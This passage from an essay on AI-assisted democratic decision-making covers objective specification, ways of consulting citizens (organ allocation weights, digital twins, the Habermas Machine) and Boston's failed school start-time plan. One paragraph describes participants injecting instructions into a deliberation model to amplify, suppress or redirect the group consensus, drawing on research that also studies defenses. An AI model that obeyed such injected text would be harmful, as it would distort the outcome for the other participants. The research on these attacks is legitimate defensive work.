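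Listing every good is not enough, though. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that value everything people value but trade the goods off differently. The paper considers the **tradeoff curve**, the set of options where no good can be increased without reducing another. It proves that for any point on the curve, some objective that values every good would lead a powerful machine to that point or extremely close to it. A restaurant's system that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could therefore serve an enormous number of meals that nobody enjoys.

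The city's three plans are all on the tradeoff curve, and a reasonable-looking specification can select any of them. But Cross and colleagues give only an existence proof, and they admit that it doesn't show how often a machine would get weights that bad. They also show that every such machine ends up on the curve, so it would at least waste nothing.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that unless people supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the resulting objective will cause a catastrophe. A ballot supplies very little, since ten yes-or-no questions carry at most ten bits of information. But the paper also proves that even a small amount of information can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. That result is encouraging for a city whose system chooses between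 three plans, but much less so for a country that hands over its whole economy.

Researchers have suggested several ways to deal with incomplete objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine does better if it leaves unlisted goods as they are, or if people keep changing its objective as the world changes. Neth replies that a machine can hardly keep something constant if nobody can measure it, and suggests stopping the machine whenever life seems to be getting worse. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single objective with many partial tests, each with its own pass mark, and examines whether a system that passes the tests it has seen will also pass those it hasn't. In the city, a system might have to pass separate tests on injuries, noise and privacy, but someone would have to set the pass marks.

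### When every specification agrees

The best reply is that much of this may not matter in practice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that people can make good decisions together without settling everything that divides them. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have given markets a larger role afterwards than Wollstonecraft would have liked, but they did not need to resolve that to agree on abolition.

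Sen calls a ranking like theirs, which leaves some pairs of options unranked, a partial ordering. We can build one for the city by counting one plan as better than another only if every faithful specification ranks it higher. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, do something similar for disagreements about inequality. They represent society's judgment with a set of formulas that differ in how strongly they favor the worse off, rather than with a single formula.

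Suppose engineers find a plan E that avoids 31 deaths a year, adds 2 minutes and costs 30 million. E is not the best on every measure, since plan B adds fewer minutes and plans A and C are cheaper, but it ranks first under all three specifications. It avoids the most deaths within either set of limits, and its score is 31 − 4 − 3 = 24, ahead of plan C's 17.5. Residents who disagree about how to trade safety against time can all support E without agreeing on the weights.

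The ends–means reply succeeds when every faithful specification ranks the same policy first. The voters left questions open, but no answer to them would change the decision, so the machine has not made a hidden value choice by picking that policy. The vaccine van with enough time to reach all ten clinics is probably a case like this.

A partial ordering of plans is useful even when no single plan comes out best. If plan F avoids 20 deaths, adds 4 minutes and costs 45 million, and plan C is better on all three counts, a system can discard F, and no one who cares only about those three things has reason to object. Narrowing hundreds of plans to a handful would be valuable to a council, which could then debate those that remain.

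But Sen's approach gives less help in choosing among the unbeaten plans. He says that when no option is better than all the others, it is reasonable to pick any option that nothing else beats. He mentions Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. It should have eaten either one, since both would have fed it. In the city, plans A, B and C are all unbeaten until someone finds plan E, but picking one at random would leave some residents with a real complaint. The poorest fifth would lose six minutes per commute under A, and eight more people a year would die under B.

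This difficulty has a mathematical version. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, drops Arrow's requirement that society rank every pair of options. He shows that, under Arrow's other conditions, the unanimous preference of some group must then decide for everyone, and society leaves a pair unranked whenever two members of that group have opposite preferences about it. If the group is small, a few people control the ranking, but if it includes everybody, one person who disagrees is enough to leave a pair unranked. A city that consults every faithful specification faces a similar trade-off, because the more specifications it admits, the fewer decisions it gets.

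Plan E shows how easily this can happen. If a resident insists that "overspending" means spending more than 20 million, only plan A is affordable and there is no longer agreement on E. Someone then has to decide whether that reading is faithful or just eccentric.

### How often would they agree?

Nobody can say how strong this reply is without knowing how often faithful specifications agree, and that is something researchers could measure. A city could do it like this:

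1. Draw a random sample of, say, 100 decisions that the city made in the past few years, along with the mandate behind each and the plans available at the time.
2. Ask several teams, including people who opposed the mandate's usual interpretation, to write specifications separately, before they see which plan each would select.
3. Show the specifications to ordinary voters, with their consequences hidden, and remove any that most voters say do not fit what they decided.
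4. Run the remaining specifications on the same plans with the same forecasts, so that differences in the results come only from differences in the specifications.
5. Count the decisions in which one plan comes first under all of them.

If the specifications agreed in 60 of the 100 decisions, the true share would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. For the 40 decisions where they disagreed, the city should record how much was at stake. Plans that differ by eight lives a year, as A and B do, need a public debate, but plans that differ by a few thousand dollars don't.

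A simple count could also mislead. A city makes thousands of routine decisions about bin collections and paint, so the specifications might agree on 95 percent of decisions while disagreeing on every one that residents care about. Reporting small and large decisions separately would be better. The share also depends on how many specifications the teams write, since adding another can lower it but never raise it. The researchers should show how the share falls as they add more, and whether it levels off.

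A system that is better at searching for plans might find more like E, which satisfy nearly everyone, or it might fill in the tradeoff curve with hundreds of intermediate plans, so that every small difference in weights changes which plan is chosen. I expect both to happen, in different areas of policy.

The most serious danger is that the specifications all leave out the same thing. If none of the teams thought to mention privacy, their specifications might all lead to the same plan, one that puts cameras on every street. Before relying on such agreement, the city would need to show the plan to people who did not help write the specifications and ask what they dislike about it.

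## The amended reply that returns undecided questions to citizens

The **amended reply** adds repeated consultation to the ends–means reply. Citizens still vote on the goals, and AI still looks for the best policy. If faithful specifications point to different plans because the vote left a value question open, the system asks citizens to answer that question before the government acts.

In the city, this might take very few questions. Ignoring cost, each plan is best over a range of weights on a commuter's minute, so residents don't have to give the system an exact weight. It can show them the three plans and ask which they prefer. If engineers have already found plan E, which came first under all three specifications, the system doesn't need to ask about the minutes.

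The amendment fixes the problem of timing, since residents answer with the plans in front of them. This satisfies the weak reading of Dewey but not the strong one, which requires people to work on the plans themselves. The amendment also stops an engineer from deciding alone what "overspending" meant. How much else it fixes depends on how the system consults residents, and researchers have tried very different methods.

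### Learning weights from people's choices

Hanson suggested inferring weights from people's choices between packages of outcomes. Lee and colleagues took a similar approach in their 2019 project *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food to places such as shelters and food pantries. The nearest recipient is the most convenient for the volunteer, but one farther away may serve poorer people or have received nothing for weeks. The project went like this:

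1. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since the last donation and so on.
2. A program fitted a model of each person's priorities. People could also write a scoring rule themselves, and then pick whichever of the two represented them better.
3. For each donation, every person's model ranked the recipients. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient no points for coming last in a ranking, one for second to last, and so on.
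4. A human dispatcher saw the recipients at the top of the combined list and made the final choice.

The counting rule can change the winner. Suppose three models rank the recipients X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. A majority puts X first, but Y wins under the Borda count, with 7 points to X's 6. The Borda count favors a recipient that everyone finds acceptable over one that most people rank first and the rest rank last. That may well be the better rule for food donations, but choosing it is a value judgment, and so is deciding whose model counts. Participants did not think everyone should have an equal vote, and gave the charity's staff the most weight.

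One round of answers can guide thousands of later donations, so this method takes little effort. But a volunteer's model votes on donations she never hears about.

### Weighing candidates for a transplant

The United States has put similar questions to people about donated organs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's allocation rules, has been moving to "continuous distribution". The older rules sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The new approach gives each candidate one score that combines all the relevant factors, so somebody has to set each factor's weight.

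Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports how OPTN consulted people about priorities for distributing kidneys. A committee had already chosen eight criteria, which make 28 pairs. For example, participants compared a medically urgent candidate with one who was very hard to match, and rated the difference in importance from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

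Suppose someone says that urgency is 3 times as important as survival after the transplant and 9 times as important as a short journey for the organ, and that survival is 3 times as important as a short journey. These answers are consistent and give urgency a weight of 69 percent, survival 23 and a short journey 8. If she instead says that survival and a short journey are equally important, she contradicts her other two answers. A standard method averages out the contradiction and gives survival about 17 percent and a short journey about 12, so it weights survival more heavily even though she said the two were equally important.

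The exercise had 431 participants. About 65 percent were professionals at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients and 1 percent came from the general public or other groups. Overall, participants judged medical urgency the most important criterion and a short journey the least. Larkin warns the committees that this was "not a public opinion survey", and also shows the results with each group counted equally. Professionals who see candidates every week probably understand the choices better than a random voter, but they have no more right to decide how much a child's claim should count against an older person's.

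OPTN consulted people about lungs in the same way from August to October 2020, and the lung score took effect on 9 March 2023. According to *Briefing to the OPTN Board of Directors on Continuous Distribution of Organs* (Alcorn, 2023), transplants rose from 1,387 in the six months before the change to 1,543 in the six months after, and removals from the waiting list because of death or severe illness fell from 111 to 82. Transplants for people with blood type O fell, although a simulation that left out some rules about incompatible blood types had predicted a rise. OPTN proposed a correction, took public comments and changed the policy in less than three months, which is roughly how the amended reply is supposed to work.

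The next revision went differently. The median journey for donated lungs had grown from 195 to 353 nautical miles, and in October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, linked the new score to a rise in organs going to people out of the official order. In November the OPTN Board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change to the weights, which HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* sets out:

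| Criterion | Weight before (%) | Weight after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Access for children and past living donors | 25 | 23.6 |
| Difficulty of finding a biological match | 15 | 14.2 |
| Placement efficiency (a shorter distance) | 10 | 15 |

Small changes like these can decide who gets a pair of lungs. Take two invented candidates who each have 40 points from the first three criteria. The first is hard to match and far away, and gets 12 points for biology and 2 for placement. The second is easier to match and nearby, and gets 5 and 8. Under the old weights the first candidate wins by 54 to 53. Under the new ones the second wins by about 54.5 to 52.1. (This leaves out another part of the change, a new formula for turning distance into points.)

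In 2020, more than 90 percent of the Lung Committee's members agreed that a candidate's biology should take priority over placement efficiency, according to OPTN (2020). Placement efficiency now carries slightly more weight than biology. The minutes in OPTN (2025) show that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system at that point, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling. It still voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that these changes would be the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting. Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, describes this as "unanimous opposition", which is a little stronger than the minutes. The letter is correct, though, that the Board decided before asking the public.

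The change took effect in May 2026, according to Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, and patients and hospitals were still sending HRSA objections in July. It lapses after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that HRSA had stopped all new work on continuous distribution in July 2025 until OPTN had dealt with out-of-order allocation. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) describes draft remedies still under review in January. Four years after 431 people compared kidney candidates, their answers had not led to a new kidney policy.

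It seems fair for a defender to say that the Board was right to revise weights that people had chosen before anyone saw how the score worked. But under the amended reply, the question should then have gone back to the people who were consulted, and it did so only after the weights had changed. The method of learning weights worked reasonably well, but no rule bound the Board to the answers.

### Predicting what voters would say

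Asking citizens takes time, so some researchers would rather predict their answers. In "augmented democracy", each citizen has a software agent, or digital twin, that represents her views on many more proposals than she could study on her own.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had chosen between two proposals at a time, drawn from 67 in the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The average volunteer had judged about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs.

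The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from each person's age, sex, education, politics and location. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reprints the results. The best model was right 76.68 percent of the time, and an older, simpler one did no better than chance. The six models mostly beat the rule that people always choose the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule cannot do.

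Predictions for the whole group improved much more. The proposals' popularity scores, when calculated from the answers of 5 percent of the volunteers (about 13 people), matched the full group's scores with an R² of about 30 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect match. Adding predictions for about 50 more people raised the R² to about 75 percent. The predictions helped less when the sample of real people was larger.

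An accuracy of 77 percent is impressive for a model given only a few facts about someone, but it would be a poor standard for a representative. If the errors were independent, the model would predict a person's answers to ten questions without a mistake only about 7 percent of the time. All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and college graduates better than people without a college degree.

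A model that predicts one group's preferences less accurately than another's can reverse a majority. Suppose 52 percent of voters want a conservative proposal and 48 percent want a liberal one, and a model correctly predicts the preferences of about 70 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. It will predict 46 percent support for the conservative proposal (0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20), so that proposal will lose.

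These were small models by current standards, but the evidence is mixed on whether newer ones with more information about each person do better. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins across 19 studies. The twins were built from extensive earlier answers by the same people, but the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2. The twins again did better for more educated people. They also did better for political moderates, so the bias was not quite the same as in Brazil.

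### Statements that a divided group can accept

A third method lets people answer in their own words. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, a 2024 paper by Tessler and colleagues, describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top statement. Members then criticize it, and the system writes a new version.

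More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

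A preference of 56 to 44 is a modest win over a trained mediator, but the machine can also work with thousands of groups at once. The more serious problem is that the statements people agree on may be too vague to settle the tradeoff. If the city's residents used the system, they might well endorse a statement like "The city should make roads much safer while protecting people on low incomes". That is hardly more specific than the nine words they started with. People who disagree about a tradeoff can often agree on a sentence that doesn't mention it, as Sunstein's legislators do.

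Defenders can fix part of this by having the group discuss plans instead of principles. A statement that supports plan C, provided the city reviews journey times after a year, would settle something, but it would probably win less agreement than a vague one.

A participant can try to manipulate the language model by typing an instruction, such as to ignore the other side, in the box meant for her opinion. In the third chapter of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero studies such attacks with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in Britain. The attacks can amplify one viewpoint, suppress another or redirect the consensus. How well they work depends on how opinion is divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Human mediators can be biased too, but they aren't vulnerable to this kind of attack. The thesis also explores defenses, including extra training for the model and a filter that detects attacks.

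In the second chapter, simulated Swiss lawmakers, each built from a real lawmaker's record, deliberate with one another. The chapter tests whether the statements they produce cover more of a party's internal disagreements than its official communications do. A party could use this method to find out what its members disagree about, but using it to decide the party's position would be much stranger.

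### Training a system to win votes

The last method lets people live under a policy for a while and then vote on it, without asking them for their values.

Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used an online investment game. Each of four players gets some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. Suppose a rich player with 10 coins contributes 5, and three poorer players with 4 coins each contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and there are several ways to divide it:

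| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players that behaved and voted like humans, to find a rule that would win as many votes as possible. New human players then tried the AI's rule and one designed by humans, and the AI's rule won the vote. It partly made up for the unequal starting positions, and it gave little to players who held back most of their coins.

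In The AI Economist (2020), by contrast, the researchers chose the objective. Zheng and colleagues built a simulated economy in which artificial workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while another AI system set their taxes to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the income, to 1, when everyone has the same. The system scored 16 percent higher on the combined measure than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

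Multiplying equality by output sets how much each counts, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose one tax policy has equality of 0.8 and output of 100, for a score of 80, and another has 0.6 and 140, for a winning score of 84. If the researchers had squared equality before multiplying, the scores would have been 64 and about 50, and the first policy would have won. Voters did not choose between these formulas. Sætra cites WeBuildAI and the AI Economist as proofs of concept that AI can be efficient and still open to popular control, but the AI Economist supports only the claim about efficiency.

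Democratic AI comes closer to what the amended reply needs. The players judged results they had experienced, so they didn't have to understand the rule or state a weight. Understanding may still matter. In a 2025 follow-up, some of the same researchers trained a system on a related game, studied what it did and wrote a similar rule that they could explain. Players preferred the explainable rule.

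But people can try two ways of sharing coins in an afternoon, while a country would need forty years to compare two pension systems. For most policies, voters would have to judge forecasts or simulations, so they would again be choosing from a table.

### How many questions can people answer?

Suppose a city makes 1,000 decisions a year that raise an open value question. A resident who spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours a year, or a month of full-time work. Christiano divided the work between citizens and experts because citizens have other jobs.

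Defenders have a good answer to this, which is to ask fewer people. If the city put each question to 500 residents chosen at random, it would need 500,000 answers in all, or one per resident per year. The result would usually be within about four percentage points of what everyone would have said, if the people who replied were typical. The city could also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change the plan, and reuse earlier answers in similar cases. (San Francisco's school district made do with a small group of officials who responded to one computed timetable after another.)

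Sampling doesn't help if the question is too hard. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, members of focus groups struggled to prioritize one hypothetical patient over another, gave inconsistent preferences, and never agreed on which criteria to use. More time and information might have helped some of them, but others may have had no view.

People also stop answering if their answers have no effect. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue". A kidney patient who made 28 comparisons in 2022 has reason to ignore the next invitation.

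### Who chooses and words the questions

In the kidney exercise, a committee chose the criteria before anyone else compared them, and where clinical data could put several criteria on one scale, OPTN used the data instead of asking participants. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN also changed the description of "a very nearby candidate", telling participants to assume that the other candidate was very far away and that the organ would need a very long flight. The clarification was sensible, but it must have affected some participants, and those who had already answered had judged a slightly different choice. In Brazil, all 67 proposals came from two candidates' programs, so an idea that neither candidate liked could not win.

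The order of questions can matter just as much, as it does with the cutters', builders' and borrowers' packages. If the system first asks people to choose between the cutters' and builders' packages, the cutters' package wins but then loses to the borrowers'. If it starts with the builders' and borrowers' packages, the cutters' package wins in the end. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the result, even though every vote is honest.

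Defenders can take much of this power away from the system's designers. A city could let opponents of a plan write one version of each question, give each version to a random half of the sample, and treat the result as unsettled if the halves answer differently. It could draw the order of votes by lot, or collect full rankings and apply a rule announced beforehand. Drawing lots would not make the winner more representative, but it would prevent anyone from choosing the order to favor an outcome.

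A harder problem is that the system may fail to detect an open value question. The amended reply promises that the system will refer such questions to citizens, but a system with no data on surveillance won't flag a plan full of cameras. Residents therefore also need a way to raise questions the system missed, such as a petition that suspends a plan until the city has put an objection to a vote. This would restore some of the occasions to object that AI rule threatened to remove.

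### Does a predicted preference authorize anything?

A wife may know with near certainty how her husband will vote, but she can't fill in his ballot. His vote matters partly because he casts it, and until he does, he can change his mind. A prediction is also based on what he, or people like him, thought before. If Dewey was right that people often form their ends while looking at the options, a model may be predicting an opinion that doesn't exist yet. Even a perfect prediction that someone will consent doesn't count as their consent, so better accuracy doesn't solve either problem.

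Defenders could reply that people authorize others to act for them all the time. A voter might appoint a digital twin, see how it intends to vote and overrule it whenever she likes. Even if she ignores its messages for a year, she has given it more explicit permission than most people give their member of parliament. This seems right for twins that people appoint, but it doesn't cover the Brazilian method, in which a model uses age, schooling and politics to infer the views of people who never answered. Under that method, the answers of other conservative graduates could be used to represent a conservative graduate from Rio who never agreed to it.

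It is safer to use predictions to decide which plans need a vote. If a model predicts that 95 percent of residents would accept a plan, the city can publish it and give people a month to object. If the model predicts an even split, or its prediction is uncertain, the city should hold a real vote. Wrong predictions would then mostly waste time, provided that people whose views the model predicts badly can object as easily as everyone else.

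### Majorities and the people they outvote

In the investment game, dividing the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players contribute is best for the three poorer players, who have three of the four votes. Training a system to win votes favors such rules. The result looks fair in the game because the rich player started with more by luck. But nothing in the training would stop the system from taking almost everything from one player if the other three would vote for it, and that player could just as easily be disabled as rich.

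Asking citizens more often doesn't help a permanent minority. If 10 percent of residents live beside the road that carries everyone else's traffic, they could lose fifty separate votes about noise by 90 to 10. In a single vote on a whole program, they could at least have bargained by supporting someone else's library in return for a noise barrier.

Defenders can have the system use a Borda count, which gives some protection to people who would hate the majority's first choice, or add rounds of criticism like the Habermas Machine's, which give dissenters a chance to change the text before anyone endorses it. These changes help when the majority doesn't care much about the point. Otherwise, minorities need constitutional limits, as people of draft age did, and defenders may fairly say that the amended reply was never meant to replace a constitution.

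They can add that a machine can show voters, before the vote, who will lose, which election campaigns seldom do. This helps only if voters care about the losers. When the Board voted 30 to 2, it had modeling for the lung score showing that the new weights spared children and people with blood type O from most of the harm but still left short people, who need small lungs, particularly exposed.

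## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

In 2017, Boston's public schools tried something close to what the ends–means reply proposes. The district consulted families and staff about goals, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a program that turned those goals into a start time for each of 125 schools. The district dropped the timetable 16 days after the School Committee approved the policy behind it. Four years later, two members of the team helped San Francisco change its school hours by a different method, and those hours lasted. Officials picked the timetable in both cities, so neither case tests rule by machine. But both can help show whether people who agree on goals still agree once they see a plan for reaching them.

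### Four goals for 125 schools

Staggered start times save Boston money on buses, because one bus can take children to a school that opens at 7:30, then to another at 8:30 and a third at 9:30. A 1990 policy sorted the schools into these three tiers and provided for rotating them every five years. The district never enforced the rotation, according to the MIT team's own account, *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019). By 2017, elementary schools in richer neighborhoods tended to start later, and 74 percent of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers.

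The district began consulting people in 2016. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), Boston Public Schools' slides for the School Committee, reports that 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff answered a survey, in addition to those who came to meetings. The survey asked people to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Times from 8:00 to 8:30 were the most popular, but opening every school then would have required far more buses. There was also no consensus, and at one large elementary school every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The slides quote a parent who concluded, "let's take the parental preference piece largely off the table".

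The district more or less did that. People who disagreed about times seemed to agree about broader aims, and officials drew four from the consultation:

- As many high-school students as possible should start after 8:00.
- As few elementary pupils as possible should finish after 4:00.
- Schools with many special-education pupils should get priority.
- Money saved on buses should go to classrooms.

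The district also wanted to pursue all four criteria equitably. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should optimize them.

Boston residents did not elect the committee, whose seven members are all appointed by the mayor. Survey response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. A defender of the ends–means reply can fairly say that the reply requires a vote on goals and that Boston never held one. Still, the district had asked thousands of people what they cared about, and its four goals were not obviously unpopular.

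### How the program chose the times

The MIT team came to the job through a competition to design better bus routes and start times. Its routing program took 50 buses off the road in 2017 without making the average ride longer, and saved almost $5 million a year. Start times were harder, because moving one school changes which buses are free for the others. The team wrote the problem roughly like this, where t(S) is the start time of school S:

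minimize Σ c(S, t(S)) + Σ c(S, t(S), S′, t(S′))

The first sum adds up a penalty for each school's start time, such as a high penalty for a high school that opens at 7:30. The second adds up a penalty for each pair of schools' start times, which is low if the same buses can easily serve both schools. Each penalty is a weighted average of the district's objectives, and Bertsimas and colleagues describe the weights as policy makers' priorities.

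There are far too many possible timetables to check every one, so the program starts with one, picks a few schools at random, and finds the best times for those schools while keeping the others' times fixed. It repeats this with new random groups until it finds no further improvement.

Different weights lead to different timetables, and the team explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs. The four goals alone did not determine which to choose. Officials considered several scenarios and picked the one labeled "Optimal" in the MIT paper. It was optimal, or nearly so, for one set of weights, and someone with other priorities could have called another timetable optimal.

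The plan met the district's goals very well. The share of high-school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74 to 6 percent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. Estimated yearly savings ranged from $12 million to $18 million. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that about 54 percent of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old times, the highest share for any of these groups was 39 percent, among white students.

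But 105 of the 125 schools (84 percent) would open at a different time. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a later paper on the project, reports a median change of one hour. Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*.

### What families saw in the timetable

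Jane Miller had three children at the Manning School, where the start time was to move from 9:30 to 7:15. She told the Mission Hill Gazette, in *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, that her family had chosen the school partly for its late start. The children's father worked nights and spent time with them in the morning. None of the four goals covered this. Miller started a petition against the plan, and more than 8,000 people signed it.

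Many opponents still supported the main goal. Parents told the Dorchester Reporter that they favored later start times for high schools but couldn't see why their own schools' times had to change so much. Five city councilors wrote that they were pleased about the high schools, but that the change "should not come at the expense of elementary school students and their families". Their letter appears in *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered*, published that December. One of the five, Michelle Wu, also said that no school's start time should change by more than an hour from one year to the next. Nobody had given the program this side constraint. Since the median change was an hour, her limit could have ruled out the new times at up to half the schools.

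So people could see the plan and still want teenagers to start school later, but they had never agreed on how much they would give up for it.

The way the district measured its goals made this worse. It counted elementary pupils who left after 4:00, so a school that closed at 1:15 scored the same as one that closed at 3:30. Parents who had complained about getting their children home in the dark presumably had 3:30 in mind. For high schools, an 8:05 start would count as a success, although pediatricians recommend 8:30.

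The Boston branch of the NAACP called the move "shameful". In a letter with other civil rights groups, it argued that parents of color more often have low-wage jobs with little flexibility, and would struggle to arrange their work around a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55, or to pay for after-school care. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed the plan. These groups objected on grounds of equity, which was also one of the reasons for the plan.

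A rough calculation suggests that they had a point. If the plan saved $12 million a year, that is about $114,000 for each school that changed its hours. After-school care at the Manning School cost $325 a month per child, or $3,250 over ten months. If 35 more children at the average school needed such care, their families would together pay as much as the district saved. (This leaves out the value of teenagers' sleep and any families whose costs would fall, so it does not show that the plan was bad. It does show that the district's savings were partly other people's expenses.)

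The superintendent, Tommy Chang, at first called the policy sound and promised to finalize the times in January. On 22 December he withdrew the timetable, writing that it would have achieved the district's goal but had disrupted family schedules more than officials intended.

### Why did the plan fail?

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, thinks the goals were sound but the district explained them badly. He had at first sided with the protesters and signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he says he changed his mind after the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, compared with about 15 percent of families in the school system. He now thinks people would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the program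 was optimizing for.

This is probably true of some people. Ito also doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily, and he compares them to people who approve of self-driving cars that sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians but would never buy one. If that describes the protesters, they still supported the goals but didn't want to give up their own start times to achieve them.

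But a better explanation would not have answered the NAACP's complaint, which was about a burden that the district's goals left out. It also would not have given Miller's husband his mornings back. And people could have agreed that the new timetable was better than the old one but still preferred one of the thousands of others, especially one that gave teenagers most of the extra sleep with half the disruption.

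Goodman thinks the district had never decided what it wanted. In The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, she points out that "equity" could mean at least three things. Suppose a rich school starts at 8:30 and a poor one at 7:30, and there are not enough buses for both to start at 8:30. If equity means sharing the unpopular early starts, the schools should take turns starting at 7:30. If it means sharing the disruption, the district can leave both start times unchanged. If it means giving each school what its families need, officials have to find out who works early shifts and who can afford child care. All three definitions are reasonable, and they lead to different timetables.

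Goodman also reports that administrators told the School Committee that "minimizing overall change in the system" was one of the possible goals that had not been chosen. A program that gives stability no weight will move a school by two hours to save a single bus, as long as the program's other goals don't suffer. This explains the size of the changes much better than Ito's account does, and it also explains how a plan could do so well by its own measures and still appall people who agreed with its aims.

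The consultation could hardly have revealed how much stability mattered. One father complained to the Mission Hill Gazette that other parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favor an earlier start. A parent whose child's school opens at 9:30 may well say yes and still be horrified by 7:15. The district's survey did ask about specific times, but a family's rating of 7:15 on a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't show how much they would mind a sudden move there from 9:30, or what improvement for teenagers would make it worthwhile.

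Giving stability more weight would have had its own drawback, because the old times favored wealthier families. Goodman accepts this, and also that too many families might have rejected the new times however well the district explained them. She would have let people try the model before its release and let families see how changing one school's time would affect the rest.

Bertsimas and colleagues' third answer is that the families' legitimate concerns "can be modeled as objectives" in the same program. They are technically right. A penalty for moving a school away from its present time fits easily into the first sum, because the penalty depends only on that school. Wu's one-hour limit also fits if the program forbids any larger move. If the district had added these and published a new timetable for comment, it would have been using something like the amended reply.

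Somebody would still have to set the penalty. The district saved about $5 million by removing 50 buses, so a bus costs around $100,000 a year. Suppose that moving one elementary school from 9:30 to 7:15 would save exactly one bus. With a penalty of $500 per minute, the 135-minute move costs $67,500, so the program makes it. At $1,000 per minute, the move costs $135,000, so the school keeps its 9:30 start. Both penalties fit the four goals equally well, so either could belong to a faithful specification.

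Some objections were also about how the district had made the decision. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, accepted that most parents at the earlier meetings had supported later start times for high schools. But in the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, it asked the district to start from a different value, respect for students and families. No term in the formula, such as a penalty for two-hour changes, would make the district treat parents with more respect.

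The MIT paper ends by praising algorithms for letting leaders ignore the "political whims of special interest groups" and follow a standard that the community has agreed on. A parent at the Manning School could reply that she was part of the community and had only just learned what the standard meant. In *Not So Apolitical, After All*, a comment on school start times, West rejects the idea that some school reforms are merely technocratic, because schools are too closely tied to families and communities.

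Of the three explanations, Goodman's fits the evidence best. Ito is probably right about some of the protesters, and the MIT team is right about what its program could do, but there was still no agreement about equity and stability. So Boston is decent evidence for the weak reading of Dewey, in which people must be able to revise their ends once they know what the means involve. It doesn't help much in deciding whether people must also work on the means, because the district never gave them a set of alternatives, with explanations, to react to.

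### San Francisco looks before choosing

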